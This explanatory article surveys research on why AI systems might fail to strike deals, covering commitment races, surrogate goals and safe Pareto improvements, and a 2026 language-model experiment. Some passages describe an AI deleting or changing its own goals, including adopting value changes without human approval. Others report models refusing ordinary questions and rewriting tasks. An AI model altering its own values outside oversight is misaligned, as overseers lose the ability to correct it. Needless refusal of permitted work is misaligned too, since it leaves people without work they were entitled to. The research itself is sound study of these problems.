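# Credible commitment and bargaining failure between AI systems: the Center on Long-Term Risk's research

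## Why might capable AI systems fail to reach a deal, and what does the power to commit change?

Bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war or an executed threat, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. People often produce such outcomes, as when neighbours spend more on lawyers than a disputed fence is worth, or states fight wars whose final terms they could have signed beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, studies how powerful AI systems, or people acting through them, could do the same on a much larger scale. In a 2021 overview of its work, CLR said it aims to reduce s-risks, meaning risks of "cosmically significant amounts of suffering". It counted suffering that agents cause on purpose among the largest of these risks. Threats can lead to such suffering when an agent demands a concession and commits to doing something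 terrible if it doesn't get it, the other side refuses, and the agent follows through.

CLR's work on the problem starts from Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Effective Altruism Foundation, the organisation CLR grew out of, posted it as a sequence on LessWrong in December 2019, while CLR's site dates it January 2020. Clifton asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation once AI has changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He expected AI systems to differ from human negotiators because they may be able to make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another in detail. The losses from a failed bargain may also grow with the power of the parties.

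CLR argues that particular mechanisms can lead even parties who reason well to fight. It grants that the ability to cooperate is useful and that very capable agents will often find ways to do it. It also acknowledges that some very smart people think it overrates the danger.

### Chicken

Game theorists describe a strategic situation as a game, which consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values that outcome. Clifton uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

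| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of Chicken, A drives on while B swerves, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, both players randomise. Suppose B drives on with probability q. Swerving then gives A −q on average, and driving on gives A (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 0.1. The same calculation applies to B, so each drives on a tenth of the time, they crash in 1% of plays, and each expects −0.1. This expected loss comes entirely from the crash, because the one-point wins and losses cancel out.

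In this equilibrium, the drivers crash less often when a crash is worse. If a crash meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, each driver would drive on only 1% of the time. The greater danger is equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium the players will settle on when a game has several. If A expects the equilibrium in which B swerves, and B expects the one in which A swerves, each driver's best reply is to drive on, and they are certain to crash.

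### Why rational parties fight

The game of Chicken leaves out negotiation, and adversaries who can negotiate seem to have even less reason to fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle about war. War harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He found three sound explanations for why they might fight anyway. The parties may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff, so they can't settle who would win by talking. They may be unable to commit to a deal because one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Or the stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne.

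Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing explanation, since states can usually add side payments or take turns. Clifton sets it aside too, using an example he credits to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In a numerical version, two countries want a territory worth 10 that they can't divide. Country A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 3. Fighting is then worth 3 to A (0.6 × 10 − 3) and 1 to B (0.4 × 10 − 3). If both trust a war simulator in which A wins 60% of the time, they can run it once and give the winner the whole territory. A then expects 6 and B expects 4.

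Whichever side loses the draw would still rather fight. If A loses, it gets nothing, whereas a real war would be worth 3 to it, so it attacks. B would also attack if it lost, because war would be worth 1 to it. Both sides know this before they run the simulation, so it can't settle the dispute unless something binds the loser to honour the result. Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems, because a deal that both sides prefer to war always exists, but they lack a way to hold each other to it.

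That leaves credibility and incomplete information, the two explanations Clifton keeps. Even parties who know everything about each other can go to war if power is shifting between them. Suppose the prize is still worth 10 and war still costs each side 3, but the prize is now divisible and what matters is who holds it next year. A would win a war today with probability 0.9, but by next year B will have grown so much that A's chance falls to 0.1. Fighting now is worth 6 to A and −2 to B. If A waits, B will be able to get 6 by fighting, so B will accept no less and A will keep 4 at most. A therefore attacks now. Both would have preferred a lasting split of 7 to A and 3 to B, but B can't credibly promise to accept 3 next year, when it could get 6 by fighting.

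Powell traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory to large, rapid shifts of this kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites the hypothesis that German fear of a rising Russia was a major contributor to the First World War. An AI developer or system that expects its rival to improve in a sudden jump would be in A's position. More knowledge can even make war more likely. In Powell's reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after growing more confident that it could not accommodate Hitler.

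CLR's 2021 overview adds three causes to these two. Agents may mistake an innocent act for a breach and punish it, they may make incompatible commitments, or they may not want to agree and may even want to harm each other. Only the last would count as a failure to align the AI with its operators. The others could prevent a deal even between systems that serve their operators faithfully.

### What commitment can secure

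A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe the agent will carry out, for instance because it can no longer do otherwise. If B could bind its future self, the preventive war above would not happen.

Commitment can also make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clifton's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

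In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the set-up by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. He called this a program game. His program compares the two source codes, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get −1. If one player submits anything else, the codes don't match, so Tennenholtz's program defects and the deviating player gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is now an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

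The construction has demanding requirements, since two programs that differ by a single comma will defect against each other. Clifton also describes what he calls credibility gaps, using the example of two robots that play by pressing buttons. A robot's code may return "cooperate" while its finger does something else. The forum essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the deeper doubt that modern AI systems, which are produced by training, may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. The essay's alternatives include an arbitrator with far more computing power than the parties, and automatic devices so simple that outsiders can see how they work. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that mutual transparency between programs had not yet found practical applications.

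### Commitment races

The power to commit also makes threats work. Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. A target that sees this will refuse, so a threat without commitment doesn't work between rational parties who meet only once. If the threatener first removes its own option to relent, the target has to take the threat seriously. Hammond and colleagues therefore call the ability to commit "dual-use". Ransomware, for example, becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data on payment. They also describe the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. It was credible because people could hardly intervene, which also meant they would have had little chance of stopping a launch triggered by mistake.

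In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now faces −1 for swerving and −10 for driving on, and swerves. So each wants to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at once they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) named this dynamic in *The Commitment Races problem*. In a commitment race, each party gains by locking in its demands before the other does, so both may lock in incompatible demands. "Before" refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, which clock time only roughly indicates.

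Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI that sees the danger may not think for longer before committing, because the race penalises delay. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more first, but each does better by committing early, when it knows least. He was not certain that the problem was big. But to the objection that brutal threats and damaging fights are rare among people today, he answered that they still happen, especially under anarchy, and that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI might do so by editing its code.

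In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a short example of how the power to commit can prevent a deal. Two AI systems contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither system can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, and both lock in their demands during that delay. By the time they find out, the demands total 120% and neither successor can change its demand.

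An AI could avoid a clash by making its demand conditional, but CLR explains why it might refuse to. Suppose A demands 60% but will back down if B has made an incompatible demand. If B knows this, its best move is to lock in a demand for 80%, because A will then settle for 20%. A foresees this and keeps its demand unconditional. B reasons the same way, so their demands can still clash.

It is unclear whether openness helps. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, which gives the two a chance to avoid committing at the same time. But in a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel only works if the other driver can see it, so openness also gives each side a reason to make the dangerous commitment.

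### Agreeing on what is fair

Clifton proposes what he calls careful commitments. Two agents want a prize worth 1. An agent that makes a crude commitment will carry out a threat unless the other side gives up the whole prize, while one that makes a careful commitment will do so only if the other side rejects a particular split, p for one agent and 1 − p for the other. An agent should prefer the careful commitment whenever its share is worth more than it expects to get from a contest of crude commitments, which Clifton suggests estimating with the randomised equilibrium of the game of Chicken.

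With the payoffs in the table, that estimate is −0.1. Any split of the prize would be better for both agents, even one that gives everything to one of them. Both therefore have good reason to prefer some careful commitment, but they need a shared rule to choose which one. The two best-known candidates in economics are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party a gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped for. Clifton concedes that the scheme fails if the agents use different rules, or even if they estimate the payoffs slightly differently, although he thinks a commitment to a longer procedure of alternating offers might be sturdier. Kokotajlo had already imagined a case in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but one counts any demand above the Nash share as bullying and the other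 counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky share. Years later they meet and go to war.

Researchers at CLR, DeepMind and several universities then tested whether something like this happens to trained agents. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of game. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins, everybody would call the same outcome cooperative. The other two games have several cooperative outcomes, which the players rank differently. The simpler one pays 4 and 1 if both players choose one option, 2 and 2 if both choose the other, and nothing if they mismatch. Two impartial and defensible rules disagree here, since a utilitarian, who adds up payoffs, picks 4 and 1, while an egalitarian, who looks to the worse-off player, picks 2 and 2.

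The team trained agents with two learning methods known to produce cooperation, then paired agents from the same training run and agents from separate runs. The separate runs represent AI systems that different companies built without consulting each other. In games with only one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together when both had learned the same notion of the common good, and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the bargaining version of the coin game, some agents treated an opponent's attempt at a more equal division as cheating and punished it.

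In that game, a utilitarian agent and an inequality-averse agent scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 is breakdown and 1 is the best result by either standard. They scored 0.92 with the roles swapped, so the damage depended heavily on which agent held which view. These are small two-player games, and each agent knew the other's payoffs, which real rivals may not. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in learning systems, but little evidence of how often it would in practice.

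Stastny and colleagues also tried a remedy in which an agent had a set of acceptable standards, switched when it detected that its opponent was following a different one, and punished only real cheating. Making one side flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which side was flexible. In the simpler bargaining game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn opponent's standard. As with backing down from 60%, whatever makes an agent easier to agree with also makes it easier to exploit.

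Clifton warned in the agenda that this research could do harm, because insights into credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. He also cited the argument that naive use of formal models had made some Cold War strategy worse. Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting which commitments AI systems may make and keeping people in the loop where the stakes are high. CLR has put much of its effort into commitments that make conflict less damaging without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. These are chiefly surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, and the broader class of safe Pareto improvements.

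## Can a threat be redirected at something harmless?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal meant to draw threats away from the goals that matter. The original player, whose interests are at stake, gives it to a representative that acts on its behalf. The representative defends the surrogate goal as firmly as the real ones, so a threatener can use it as leverage. If the threatener carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, the original player loses nothing.

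The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann first published and named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Clifton notes that Raub had suggested a related idea in 1990, that players might change their own preferences to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

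Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, independently came to a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He worried that an AI containing a complete description of human values would also contain a description of the worst possible outcomes. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of the AI's goals, it would pursue those outcomes. An extortionist would also know exactly what to threaten. Yudkowsky considered adding a rule that the worst possible event is a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. A malfunctioning AI would then cover the universe in paper, and an extortionist would threaten to write the string. But he thought the AI would delete the rule, an objection that applies to surrogate goals in general.

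### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays him. Suppose Alice had earlier changed her values so that she cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive.

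She might well pay, because her new values would make the sphere terrible to her. The trick removes the worst result of a refusal, but Baumann acknowledges that extortion could still transfer resources, possibly to somebody malicious.

People can't change their values at will, although Baumann wonders whether people's anger at flag burning works a little like a surrogate goal. An AI system might be able to change its own values, or its developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start. Baumann imagines a system that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. The most effective way to extort it might be to threaten to kill people.

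### The threat game

Clifton's agenda gives an example in which a threatener demands something worth 5 from a target. A default threat is against what the target really values, and carrying it out lowers the target's payoff by 10 and the threatener's by 2. A surrogate threat is against the surrogate goal, and carrying it out lowers the threatener's payoff by slightly less, 1.9.

| Outcome | Original player | Representative | Threatener |
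|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default threat, target gives in | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Default threat, target refuses | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Surrogate threat, target gives in | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Surrogate threat, target refuses | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

Without the surrogate goal, the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either the threatener threatens and the target gives in, or the target is set to refuse and the threatener makes no threat. As in Chicken, each side may expect a different equilibrium, so that the threatener threatens, the target refuses, and they get −2 and −10 respectively.

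Once the surrogate goal is in place, the threatener has no reason to make the default threat. If the target gives in, the threatener's payoff is 5 with either threat. If the target refuses, its payoff is 0.1 higher with the surrogate threat. The surrogate threat therefore weakly dominates the default threat, meaning it is never worse for the threatener and sometimes better.

Suppose the target gives in half the time. With default threats, the threatener expects 1.5 and the original player −7.5. With surrogate threats, the threatener expects 1.55 and the original player −2.5. Both are better off, and the original player now loses only when it gives in. Threats also become slightly more tempting, because the threatener loses a little less by carrying out a surrogate threat. A default threat is worth making if the target gives in more than 28.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a surrogate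 threat.

This depends on the representative treating the two threats alike, which is why its payoff for a refused surrogate threat is −10, although the original player's is 0. If the representative ignored threats against the sphere, the threatener would go back to threatening Alice's life. The target can be only slightly less likely to give in to the surrogate threat than to the default one. If it gives in to default threats half the time, the threatener prefers the surrogate threat only if the target gives in to it at least 49.3% of the time.

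Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), calls the required property "concession equivalence". The target must be exactly as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would be α times as bad for the threatener to carry out. In Clifton's game, α is 2 divided by 1.9, or about 1.05. Ideally it would be barely above 1, but a target whose promise isn't fully believed may have to choose a higher α to compensate the threatener for the risk that a surrogate threat won't work. DiGiovanni points out that the target needn't change what it values, because a policy of responding to threats in this way is enough if others believe it.

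### What makes a good surrogate

Baumann doesn't want the new goal to interfere with the rest of Alice's life, so he gives the spheres an odd diameter. Because such spheres practically never occur, she won't spend her days preventing them. A neater version would lie dormant until somebody made a threat, and Alice would object only to spheres made as a result. But she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats, and Baumann thinks it is quite hard to tell a threat from an ordinary offer to trade. If a dormant goal did work, he suggests, it could even be to prevent something Alice would be delighted to see, so that carrying out the threat would benefit her, but he calls this variant particularly brittle.

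The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the real goals. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could violate both the surrogate and her real goals by killing her. Even with the sphere, he might threaten to make it and also kill her, to add pressure. Baumann proposes making the harm grow with the sphere's size, without limit, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can promise a bigger sphere.

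The change in Alice's goals must also be credible, because Bob chooses his threat according to what he believes she cares about. If she has changed but he thinks she is pretending, he threatens her life as before. She still values her life and responds as she would have anyway, so the surrogate goal fails but doesn't make things worse. Timing is also a problem, because once Alice really hates the sphere, she has a strong reason to hide it to avoid inviting threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

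Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that it is hard to make a surrogate goal credible while leaving the rest of an agent's behavior unchanged. We learn what others value mostly by watching what they do. Someone who constantly avoids danger shows that they want to live, but someone who has never acted against platinum spheres gives no sign of minding them. Alice could use resources to fight spheres so that others believe her, but she would then have less for her other goals. It would be better if outsiders could inspect an AI's goals directly or run a faithful simulation of it. Clifton suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A target could use them to show that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. These methods depend on future technology, and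 the opacity of trained AI systems may prevent them from working.

Baumann's last requirement is that the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them more attractive, Alice would lose more to extortion. Making them less attractive would leave threateners worse off, and they may punish the change to discourage others from trying it. The punishment would target Alice's real goals, because she has no others when she is deciding whether to change. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive, and he allows that a firm policy of never giving in may turn out to be valuable. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later and more hostile measures is directed at the surrogate.

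Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Better mining could make the sphere cheap, or industry could use up the platinum. Baumann would prefer a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the real goal, or a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation.

### The price of not knowing

In Clifton's game, everyone knows that the surrogate threat takes 0.1 less from the threatener's payoff than the original threat does. Suppose instead that Bob has a friend who would kill Alice as a favour. The death threat is then easier for him than the surrogate threat, but Alice doesn't know about the friend, so she can't allow for this. She can make the sphere attractive enough as a target that even most threateners with such friends would choose it, but she then bargains from a weaker position with all of them.

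Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled this trade-off. Let θO be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θS its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these numbers, and it picks the surrogate if θS is higher. If p is the probability that a threat ends in execution and T is the harm to the target's real goal, the surrogate is worth

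p × T × P(θS > θO)

to the target. The cost arises because a threatener that can follow through more cheaply can hold out for more. Using the Nash bargaining solution, Baumann puts the expected extra concession at α/2 times the average amount by which θS exceeds θO, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 for how credible the threat is, and has nothing to do with DiGiovanni's α.

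In his example both payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's average is higher by an amount μ that the target chooses. With fully credible threats, his formulas give these values:

| μ | Chance that the threat hits the surrogate | Expected extra concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

So a surrogate that is only as attractive as the real goal fails half the time. Moving μ from 1 to 2 adds 16 percentage points of protection and loses about 0.43 in value, which is worthwhile if p × T is above roughly 2.6. If one threat in twenty is carried out, the harm must exceed about 53. The change may not be worthwhile for a modest threat, but it looks worthwhile for threats of enormous harm, which are CLR's main concern.

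A threatener may also be unsure how much the target minds the surrogate. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, showed that the effect of this uncertainty depends on what the threatener stands to gain. A threatener that gains disproportionately from very vulnerable victims may prefer the uncertain target, but one that mostly fears wasting its effort on an invulnerable victim will threaten the surrogate only if it seems much more vulnerable than the real goal. Baumann gives an example of the second kind. If that threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the real goal is, and its estimate of the surrogate's vulnerability has a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale, the median estimate has to be about 1.65 times the real goal's vulnerability before it will threaten the surrogate instead. With a standard deviation of 2, the factor is 7.4. Baumann didn't know whether real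 threateners are like this.

### Keeping the goal once you have it

Yudkowsky objected that an AI with the paper rule would see that the rule is the only reason anyone would write the string. The AI could then keep anyone from writing it by deleting the rule from its successor's goals. In the same way, Alice could protect the world from platinum spheres by no longer caring about them.

As a partial fix, Yudkowsky suggested choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so that deleting the rule wouldn't prevent it, and giving it so little weight that the AI would make only a small effort against it. He preferred not to give an early AI a full description of human values. Baumann replied that Alice could commit to making no further changes, for instance by also caring about keeping her current values. He conceded that nobody knows quite how to implement this, and that a flat ban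 on changing values might block changes an agent later has good reason to make. He also thought the problem disappears for agents that follow updateless decision theory, who choose the best overall policy and stick to it instead of choosing the best act at each moment. Such an agent would take the sphere seriously because that is part of the best policy, without needing to change its values, but Bob would still have to believe that it reasons this way.

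A related worry is that Alice might adopt surrogates for her surrogate. She now truly dreads the sphere, so she has the same reason to protect herself from sphere threats as she once had with death threats, and this could lead her to a second surrogate and then a third. Clifton points out that each one has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the concessions add up. If every layer cut the threatener's loss from carrying out a threat by 5%, as in his game, ten layers would reduce it from 2 to about 1.2, and a threat would be worth making if the target gave in just 19% of the time. A commitment against further changes would also prevent this.

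DiGiovanni imagines developers who, to keep their AI aligned, prohibit it from changing its values without human approval. This rule would also cover surrogate goals, so if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve, the surviving AI could never adopt one. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human. The exception would be narrow, but the AI would have to judge correctly that it was adopting only a surrogate goal.

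### When many people share a goal

Alice's family also want her to live, so a threat to kill her pressures all of them. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, a threat against Alice's sphere pressures only Alice, and Bob may go back to the death threat because it pressures the whole family. If people with only partly overlapping goals all choose the same surrogate, each of them is exposed to threats meant for someone else.

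Baumann's solution is a mapping from real goals to surrogate goals that preserves the distances between goals. The more similar two people's goals are, the more similar their surrogates would be. Everyone would have to use the same mapping, and since the choice of surrogate is arbitrary, it is unclear how they would agree on a mapping without communicating. Some would also be tempted to cheat by choosing a rare surrogate, which might attract fewer threats, or a popular one, which might have powerful defenders. Baumann thought that solving these problems would first require a better theory of threats among many parties, which he did not offer.

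### A test with language models

In April 2026 a team of five that included Oesterheld and Clifton reported what it believed to be the first experiment on surrogate goals. The team tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money exactly like an ordinary threat. It wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the default version the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the models hadn't begun to give in to everything.

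The team asked each model 20 times per scenario whether the victim should give in, because the aim was for it to recommend giving in equally often to both kinds of threat. A model that recommends giving in to the threat of rumours 5 times out of 20 should do the same for the threat to burn money. Some models needed elaborate instructions before the test made sense. In early trials, some never recommended giving in to any threat, and even strong models often recommended giving in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

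The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat surrogate and default threats identically. The second method was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the training examples, the model gave each kind of response to surrogate threats as often as it already did to default threats. Examples that GPT-3.5 wrote itself worked better than examples from GPT-4, a stronger model.

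The last method splits the work into three steps, each run in a separate context without the instructions for the others. The model first checks whether the text contains someone's threat to burn their own money. If it does, the model replaces that threat with an ordinary one of the same cost. It then responds to the rewritten text with its usual instructions. The team also tried a version that used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

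Fine-tuning matched the default responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. The order was the same across the models tested. A mean squared error of 0.001 on the team's measure corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points in how often a model gives in. Even a gap that small could matter. In Clifton's game, if the target gave in to 47% of surrogate threats and 50% of default threats, the threatener would switch to surrogate threats only if carrying one out reduced its payoff by less than about 1.6, instead of 1.9.

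The team also tested whether the models would start protecting banknotes when nobody was threatening anyone, which is Baumann's worry about interference. It used 1,216 scenarios in which money was at risk of burning, for example in an accident or a piece of performance art. The three-step method changed behaviour by about 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning by about 9%. Simple prompting changed it by a little over 5% when the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10% when it didn't. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Simple prompting made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions.

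Overall the team favoured the three-step method, despite one conspicuous failure. The rewriting requires the model to write out a harmful threat, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the team got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the exact error rates matter less than the finding that quite simple methods can work. The scenarios were also easy in that every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart and the target could only give in or not. A real target might respond to a smear campaign with its own advertisements, and the equivalent response to someone burning money is unclear. A default threat might also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

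The experiment had no live opponent making threats, so it tested whether a model can be made to respond in the right way, but not whether an opponent would believe that it will. The team suggests measuring how much other agents can extract from a target with each kind of threat, which would take the opponent's beliefs into account.

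## Can representatives be instructed so that everyone gains, however they play?

Surrogate goals are meant for cases where one party threatens another. Many conflicts, such as a dispute between two countries over the same territory, have no clear threatener and target. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a broader method that covers these too, with surrogate goals as a special case.

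In their model, each original player hands the game to a representative, such as a person on a contract or a piece of software. The original players trust their representatives to play well but can't predict what they will do. By default, the original players tell their representatives to play the game as it stands. They can instead agree to forbid some actions and to have the representatives pursue different payoffs in the game that remains. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change of this kind that leaves no original player worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

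In symbols, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the altered one. Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ, and uᵢ is the true payoff of original player i. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty,

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i.

The SPI is strict if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. Both sides of the inequality use the original players' true payoffs, even though the representatives may pursue other payoffs in Γˢ.

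### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that discover oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
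| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left, which form a game like Chicken. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war.

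Suppose both countries forbid their commissions to raise an army. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war, with a payoff of −3 each, although such a clash is actually harmless and gives each country 1.

| Default outcome (both armed) | Countries' payoffs | New outcome (both unarmed) | Payoffs the commissions pursue | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
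| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country gains 4, and otherwise nothing changes. Each country's expected gain is therefore four times the probability of war, so neither can expect to lose, even if they disagree about that probability or have no idea what it is.

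An ordinary peace deal lacks this advantage. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2. No outcome gives the two countries more than 2 in total, so no fixed settlement or lottery could give both what they expect.

The false payoff of −3 is essential. If the commissions had no armies and pursued their countries' true payoffs, each would do better to demand the desert no matter what the other did. Both would therefore demand it, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert outright would then be worse off.

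### Reasoning from one game to another

The argument makes two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number, and adding a constant to them.

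Each assumption supports a claim about how the outcomes of two games are related, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence. For example, if both commissions would demand the desert with armies in the original game, both will demand it without armies in the altered game. These claims can be chained together. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an altered game is an SPI exactly when some valid correspondence matches each outcome of the original game only with outcomes that are at least as good for everyone.

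In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) studied how to draw such conclusions in general. The problem is computationally hard (co-NP-complete) when the assumptions about how outcomes correspond are arbitrary. For natural assumptions, including the two above, applying simple rules such as chaining yields every valid conclusion.

Representatives that satisfy both assumptions are possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative has a book with a page for every possible strategic structure, and that each page recommends one action. A representative removes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches the remaining game and plays the recommended action.

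Real representatives may behave differently. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which depends on names and context as well as payoffs. A commission of generals might have a tradition of standing firm that doesn't apply to a contest between unarmed envoys. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest counting such context as part of the game, so that the assumption applies only to games with the same context. That makes the assumption more plausible but harder to apply, because a real game and its substitute will rarely share all their context.

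The assumption about dominated actions can fail if the representatives meet repeatedly or can make further commitments of their own. This is a serious restriction for AI systems, because their ability to make commitments is one reason to expect bargaining failure. The representatives must also act on the payoffs they are given, and even the fine-tuned language model in the surrogate-goal experiment did so only approximately.

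### Holding both sides to the change

If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could keep its own and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. So each country's instruction has to depend on the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this with one of Tennenholtz's program games, adding a command that tells the representative to play a given game as well as it can, without specifying how.

Every player submits the same program, which has the representatives play the SPI if all the programs match. If one player submits something else, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can result from an equilibrium of this kind, provided that default play gives each player at least that lowest payoff. In the Demand Game, the punishment is to raise an army and demand the desert, which leaves the punished country with at most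 0. Neither country ever gets less than 0 under the SPI, so neither gains by submitting a different program. But the theorem doesn't show that the players would choose this equilibrium over the others.

Sometimes one player can bring about an SPI alone. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each send a robot to work on a project. The robots do best if they choose the same project, but the players prefer different ones. The robots also share a resource, which Robot 1 can steal and Robot 2 can guard, though guarding it leaves both somewhat worse off. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards.

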